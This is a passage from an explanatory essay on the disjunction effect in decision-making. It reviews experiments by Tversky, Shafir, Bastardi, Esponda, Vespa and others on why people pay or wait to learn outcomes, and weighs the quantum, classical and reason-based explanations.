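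There is better evidence for quantum models than the disjunction effect. The models can represent how the order of questions affects answers, and Broekaert and colleagues found that their quantum model captured the main features of their gambling data, including the order effects, while a comparable classical model did not. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens do not dispute that quantum models may be useful, but they object to using the disjunction effect as the reason for adopting them.

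### Replies from 2026

*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) repeats the older view that a Bayesian model, which follows the ordinary rules for conditional probability, cannot produce a disjunction effect. But it adds that a classical model can if one question disturbs the answer to the next, so even on this view the effect does not require quantum mathematics.

Nasu and Maruyama accept Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's argument when "pass" and "fail" refer to what actually happened. They object that the law then holds automatically and gives no information about how people decide. They prefer to treat the events as states of mind, so that "pass" means the student expects to have passed. On this reading, putting 54% and 57% into the formula means assuming that every student who has not seen their grade is still certain of it.

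Their alternative adds people who are unsure. They develop it for the prisoner's dilemma and expect the idea to extend to other problems. For the vacation problem, suppose that 10% of the students feel certain they passed, 10% feel certain they failed and 80% are unsure. If about 26% of the unsure students buy, the total is

0.1 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.57 + 0.8 × 0.26 ≈ 0.32.

The percentages now fit, and the law of total probability holds.

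Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model of this kind can match any three rates between 0 and 100%, including all those the standard quantum model can produce. This answers the claim that classical probability cannot account for the data, but it also means that no set of three percentages could count against their model. The experiments did not measure the 26%, which is just the value needed to produce the right total. Researchers could measure it by asking students how likely they think it is that they passed, then comparing the choices of confident and unsure students.

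## Why people pay or wait to know

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir argue that people pay or wait to know an outcome because they want a clear reason before they act and do not think through each possibility.

These explanations make different predictions. If people want a clear reason, the effect should appear when the two outcomes give different reasons for the same choice, such as reward after a pass and consolation after a fail in the Hawaii problem, but not when one reason covers both. A student whose sister is getting married in Honolulu has the same reason to go either way, and should buy the ticket without waiting for the result. If people instead wait because they don't think through the outcomes, the wedding should make less difference to their choice, but asking them to consider each outcome should remove the effect.

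The drop in acceptance disappeared when students read the gamble on a single page, even though their reasons for betting after a win and after a loss presumably differed as much as before. This favors the idea that people do not think the outcomes through. However, "I would accept either way" is also a clear reason, and perhaps the students found it only because they saw everything on one page. The two ideas may therefore describe one process, in which people who don't think ahead miss the reason that would have decided their choice.

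Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, extend the idea about reasons to many other decisions. They suggest that people look for reasons, and construct them if necessary, to resolve a conflict and justify their choice to themselves and others. This account is plausible but very flexible, since a psychologist can find a reason for almost any choice after it is made. A test like the wedding one would be more informative.

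### Cooperating with an unknown opponent

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma give some of the best support for the idea that people fail to think through each possible outcome. Shafir and Tversky's participants usually defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but often cooperated when they did not know it. They played for real money and met a new opponent in each game. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, also from 1992, Shafir and Tversky attribute this pattern to a failure to consider each branch of the decision tree.

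This game had no fee and gave players no extra day to think, so most of the reasons that could justify paying the $5 don't apply to cooperating.

Another possible explanation is what Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) explains this as acting as if your choice could affect something it cannot, without believing that it can. A player might cooperate as though this would make the opponent cooperate too. This reason to cooperate disappears once the player knows the opponent's move, because the move can no longer be influenced.

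If quasi-magical thinking is why people cooperated, the game has little to do with the Hawaii problem, because paying $5 to wait does not look like an attempt to influence a grade. But Shafir and Tversky also let players find out the opponent's move before choosing, and Bastardi and Shafir report that players did so on more than 80% of trials. Quasi-magical thinking does not explain this very well, since a player who looks gives up the illusion of influence. Looking is much closer to what the students did when they paid to learn their grade.

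Shafir and Tversky interpret Newcomb's problem in a similar way. You can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and a visible $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, but many people take only the closed box. This example is more contentious because some philosophers think taking one box is rational.

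### Asking people to think through the cases

Economists have since tested directly whether people make mistakes because they don't think through the cases. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) used five classic problems in which the participant's choice affects the payment in only some cases.

One of these was a vote on the color of a ball. A computer draws a ball from a jar of seven white balls and three black ones. If the ball is white, two computer voters both vote white. If it is black, one votes white and the other votes black. The participant casts the third vote without seeing the ball, and wins $5 if the majority votes for the right color. The participant's vote matters only when the computers split, which happens only when the ball is black, so the participant should vote black. But 85% voted white, the more common color in the jar.

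Another was a bet devised by Daniel Ellsberg. A jar holds 30 red balls and 60 yellow or blue balls in an unknown mixture, and one ball is drawn. Participants first choose between a bet that pays $10 if the ball is red or blue and one that pays $10 if it is yellow or blue. They then choose between betting on red alone and on yellow alone. Within each question, a blue ball pays the same under both bets, so anyone who chooses the bet that includes yellow in one question should do the same in the other. More than half of the participants switched between red and yellow.

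Esponda and Vespa gave a second group the same problems in a different form. They told these participants what they would receive in the cases where their choice did not matter, and asked them to choose as if they were in a case where it did. A third group saw all the payments and a note about when their choice would matter, but made an ordinary choice.

| Share who voted white or switched colors | Standard form | Payments spelled out | Asked to choose as if the relevant case had happened |
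|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 85% | 78% | 46% |
| Ellsberg's bet | 58% | 44% | 28% |

Spelling out the payments made no significant difference, but asking people to imagine the relevant case did. Errors also fell by about half in two of the other three problems, but did not change significantly in the third, a version of the Allais paradox, which is a pair of choices between safe and risky prizes.

Esponda and Vespa also gave 131 people both forms of every problem, and report that between 20% and 73% of them broke the sure-thing principle, depending on the problem. The 73% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from Ellsberg's bet, where a person could break the principle on either of two questions. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would break it 75% of the time. The fall in errors is better evidence, because coin tossing would make the same share of people, 50%, switch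 colors in both forms.

People may find it hard to keep several cases in mind, or to reason about cases that are only possible. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, used a problem about buying a company to separate these difficulties. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, describe a simple version. The company is equally likely to be worth $20 or $120 to its owner, and it is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner accepts any bid that at least matches the company's value to them. A bid of $120 therefore gains $60 or loses $90, an average loss of $15, while a bid of $20 gains $10 or nothing.

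Only about a fifth of the participants made the better bid. More than twice as many did when the experimenters told them that both companies existed and that their bid would go to each. They still had two companies to consider, but neither was hypothetical.

This supports the idea that people who don't know an outcome fail to think through the possibilities, even when they could. But the vacation problem requires much less reasoning than the voting or company problems, because a student only has to ask "would I go if I'd passed?" and "would I go if I'd failed?" Some people who break the sure-thing principle also may not want to follow it even if they noticed, and Niederle and Vespa say that no experiment has directly tested this.

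### How waiting changes the later choice

The vacation problem ends when the student decides to pay, so we don't know what the students would have chosen once they learned their grade. Bastardi and Shafir studied what people chose after getting the information they had waited for. They asked students about an interesting course that would not run again before they graduated. One group learned that the usual excellent professor was on leave and that a less popular one would teach it. The other group did not know who would teach it but could wait a day to find out. Those who waited then learned that it would be the less popular professor.

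| | Less popular professor known from the start | Professor unknown at first |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at once | 82% | 42% |
| Declined at once | 18% | 2% |
| Waited, then enrolled | – | 29% |
| Waited, then declined | – | 27% |

In a separate group, everyone enrolled when the excellent professor was teaching. So only the 18% who would refuse the less popular professor needed to know who would teach, but 56% waited to find out. If the groups were alike, at least 38% of the students waited for information that would not have changed their choice had they known it from the start.

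Nearly half of those who waited then declined, but many of them would have declined anyway. It is fairer to compare the share of all students in each group who declined, which was 29% when they had to find out and 18% when they knew from the start. Waiting seems to have changed the decision of about one student in nine.

Bastardi and Shafir think that people infer their preferences partly from their own behavior. A student who has waited to find out who is teaching a course assumes that it must matter, and so treats the less popular professor as a reason not to take it. Waiting can also make people more likely to say yes. When participants played a loan officer, 29% approved a mortgage for an applicant with an unpaid $5,000 debt. Others first waited to find out whether the debt was $5,000 or $25,000. Learning that it was $5,000 was then good news, and 72% approved the mortgage. When the alternative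 was $1,000, the same debt was bad news, and 29% of those who waited approved it.

The largest effect came from a scenario about a CD player on sale at half price. The buyer's amplifier had broken, and they might have to pay $90 to repair it. The buyer turned out to owe the money in every version, but Bastardi and Shafir varied how people learned this.

| How people learned about the $90 bill | Bought the CD player in the end |
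|---|---|
| Knew from the start | 91% |
| Read that it was uncertain, then that it was due, before choosing | 75% |
| Could wait a day because the shops were shut | 77% |
| Could wait a day to find out about the bill | 55% |

Raising the question of the bill lowered purchases by about 16 percentage points, and letting people wait for the answer lowered them by another 20. About 70% waited in both of the last two versions. Most people who waited because the shops were shut later bought, so delay alone did not deter people.

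In a further version, people had to decide without knowing about the bill, and 74% bought the CD player. Anyone who would buy it with a $90 bill would surely buy it without one, so at least 91% should have bought. This shortfall would be stronger evidence against the sure-thing principle than the vacation problem if not knowing had caused it. But nearly the same share, 75%, bought when they read about the uncertainty and then learned the answer. The mention of a possible bill may have put people off, whether or not they ever found out about it.

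Two of the experiments involved real decisions. Bastardi and Shafir offered 45 students a raffle for a tape player, which the winner would have to pay for. When the students knew the price was $30, 57% entered. When the price would be either $10 or $30, only 14% entered at once, and 23% had entered by the time they learned it was $30. In the other experiment, students could accept $2 out of a $10 pot or veto the split, which left both players with nothing. Of those who saw the $2 offer immediately, 20% vetoed the split, compared with 35% of those who could first choose to wait and see whether the offer was $2 or $5. Both differences were significant, although the raffle was very small.

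In the course and CD player problems, waiting was free, so someone who waits and then buys anyway has lost nothing, and waiting does not break the sure-thing principle. Declining something after the wait looks inconsistent if they would have taken it had they known from the start. In the vacation problem, paying to wait is itself the suspected mistake, whatever the student does next.

When 34 people answered both versions of the CD player problem, only one switched from buying to not buying, but 56% still chose to wait. They apparently already knew what they would do, which suggests that many people who wait want something other than the information.

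### Waiting with nothing to learn

Tykocinski and Ruffle (2003), in *Reasonable Reasons for Waiting*, found that many people choose to wait even when they will learn nothing new by waiting. More people chose to wait when the delay on offer was longer, and those who waited were less confident about committing themselves. Tykocinski and Ruffle suggest that waiting helps people come to terms with an imperfect option, such as a good course with the wrong professor.

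Bastardi and Shafir did not offer a wait to people who already knew about the professor or the repair bill, so their results don't show how many would have waited anyway. In the vacation problem, Tversky and Shafir offered the $5 option to everyone, and about 30% of the students who knew their grade took it. Low confidence is a natural explanation for their choice, and probably also explains the choice of a similar share of the students who did not know their grade.

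In *Weighing waiting* (2007), Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues added a penalty for delay. They ran two experiments at Wesleyan University, each with 160 students in four groups of 40. In the course problem, the course had either six seats left or only one, so waiting could mean losing a place. In the CD player problem, the shop would hold the last player overnight for a nonrefundable fee of $5 or $25. Half of the students already knew that the less popular professor was teaching or that the $90 bill was due. The other half would find out the next day.

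| Problem | Penalty for waiting | Waited, bad news known | Waited, result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Low (six seats left) | 32% | 48% |
| Course | High (one seat left) | 21% | 0% |
| CD player | Low ($5 fee) | 43% | 35% |
| CD player | High ($25 fee) | 27% | 3% |

When the penalty was low, not knowing the result made no significant difference in either problem. When it was high, almost nobody who didn't know the result waited to learn it, but more than a fifth of those who already knew it still waited. Duncan and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought people who already knew the result would find it easier to decide once delay became expensive.

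Duncan and colleagues suggest that a student who doesn't know who will teach the course can reason, "I'd definitely want it with the good professor, and I might want it with the other one, so enrolling is the better bet." A student who knows that the good professor is away knows only that they might want the course, and still can't decide. This is a reasonable guess, but Duncan and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and did not measure anyone's confidence.

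The CD player problem with a $5 fee is very close to the vacation problem. In both, a bargain is about to expire, and the buyer can pay the same small fee to wait for a fact they will soon learn. But the students in the vacation problem were about 30 points more likely to pay when they did not know their grade, while Duncan and colleagues found a difference of 8 points in the other direction. With groups of 40, chance could hide an increase of about 13 points, but not one of 30. The course problem is less clear, because its 16-point increase could be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

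Duncan and colleagues do not claim that low confidence explains every disjunction effect. They point out that a missing repair bill leaves only a small gap in an otherwise clear decision, while a student who does not know whether they passed may be unsure what they want from a holiday at all. The two cases also differ under Tversky and Shafir's idea about reasons. People buy the CD player because it is half price, whatever the repair bill, but their reason for going to Hawaii depends on whether they passed. If differing reasons produce the effect, it should appear for Hawaii and not for the CD player, which is roughly what happened.

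Low confidence therefore explains about half of the payments in the unknown-grade group, and something about not knowing the grade explains the rest. Raising the fee in the Hawaii problem to $25 would be a useful test. If the students behaved like those in Duncan and colleagues' experiments, most of those who did not know their grade would stop paying, while some of those who knew it would keep paying.

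### When paying is reasonable

Some defenses of the payment make it consistent with the sure-thing principle, while others only make it easier to forgive.

Paying is consistent if the student is paying for time to reflect as well as for the grade. But such a student should also pay when they already know their grade. Wanting time to reflect is therefore a good defense of the 30% who paid in those versions, but it doesn't account well for the extra 30% who paid only when the grade was unknown.

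Unsettled preferences are a better defense of that extra 30%. Suppose a student has even odds of passing and values the trip at $200 above its price after a pass. They don't know how they would feel after a fail. They think there is a three-in-four chance that the trip would still be worth $120 to them, and a one-in-four chance that they would be miserable and it would be worth minus $80. Buying now is worth

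0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × (0.75 × $120 + 0.25 × (−$80)) = $135.

If they wait, they can stay at home in the miserable case, so waiting is worth

0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × (0.75 × $120 + 0.25 × $0) − $5 = $140.

Paying is the better choice for this student and is consistent with the principle, because they do not yet know whether they would buy after a fail. Three out of four such students would buy after a fail. An experimenter who asked them what they would do after a pass, after a fail, and before knowing the result would count those who would buy after a fail as breaking the principle, although they had chosen sensibly given what they knew about themselves.

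This defense works only if students have to receive the grade to find out how they would feel. If they could find out by briefly imagining that they had failed, they would gain nothing by paying the $5. Students in the known-grade versions also had to imagine their result, and about 70% of them decided immediately. But people don't always predict their own disappointment well, so it is reasonable to doubt an imagined answer.

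The sure-thing principle applies even to a small fee, though the fee's size makes paying it more excusable. Five dollars is very little compared with the price of a holiday, and a person who routinely pays small sums to avoid large mistakes will probably do well overall. Bastardi and Shafir accept that seeking cheap, relevant information is usually sensible.

People can also wait for information that should not affect their choice. When the repair bill for the amplifier was going to be either nothing or $90, about 70% of Bastardi and Shafir's participants waited to find out. If they waited because a $90 bill would make them refuse, they would also refuse at $180, so they should have had no reason to wait to learn which of those two amounts it was. But 92% waited when the bill was going to be either $90 or $180. Their waiting does not seem to reflect a careful judgment about which information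 could change their minds.

Finally, the wording of the problem may justify the choice to wait. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation assume that what they are told is relevant. A student who reads about an exam, a missing grade and a chance to wait for it could therefore reasonably conclude that the grade is supposed to matter. Bagassi and Macchi's *Pragmatic approach to decision making under uncertainty* (2006) examines the disjunction effect from this angle. Linguists use "pragmatic" to describe how context shapes what people understand.

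The payment is consistent if the student takes the wording to imply that a fail would make the trip a bad idea, perhaps because they would need the time to study. They would then not buy after a fail, so they have good reason to wait, though they are solving a slightly different problem from the one posed. If they follow the hint without considering what they would do after a fail, the wording explains why they pay, but paying is still a mistake.

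In the CD player experiments, merely mentioning the uncertain bill lowered purchases from 91% to 75%, which suggests that hints do affect people. But the experiments don't show that a hint makes people wait. Both versions mentioned that the bill was uncertain, and just as many people waited when the option to wait referred to closed shops as when it referred to the bill. Bastardi and Shafir add that offering a choice between deciding now and waiting also implies that the information might not matter. A version of the vacation problem that offered the same two days for $5, without mentioning that the grade would arrive meanwhile, would show how much of the extra 30% depends on the hint.
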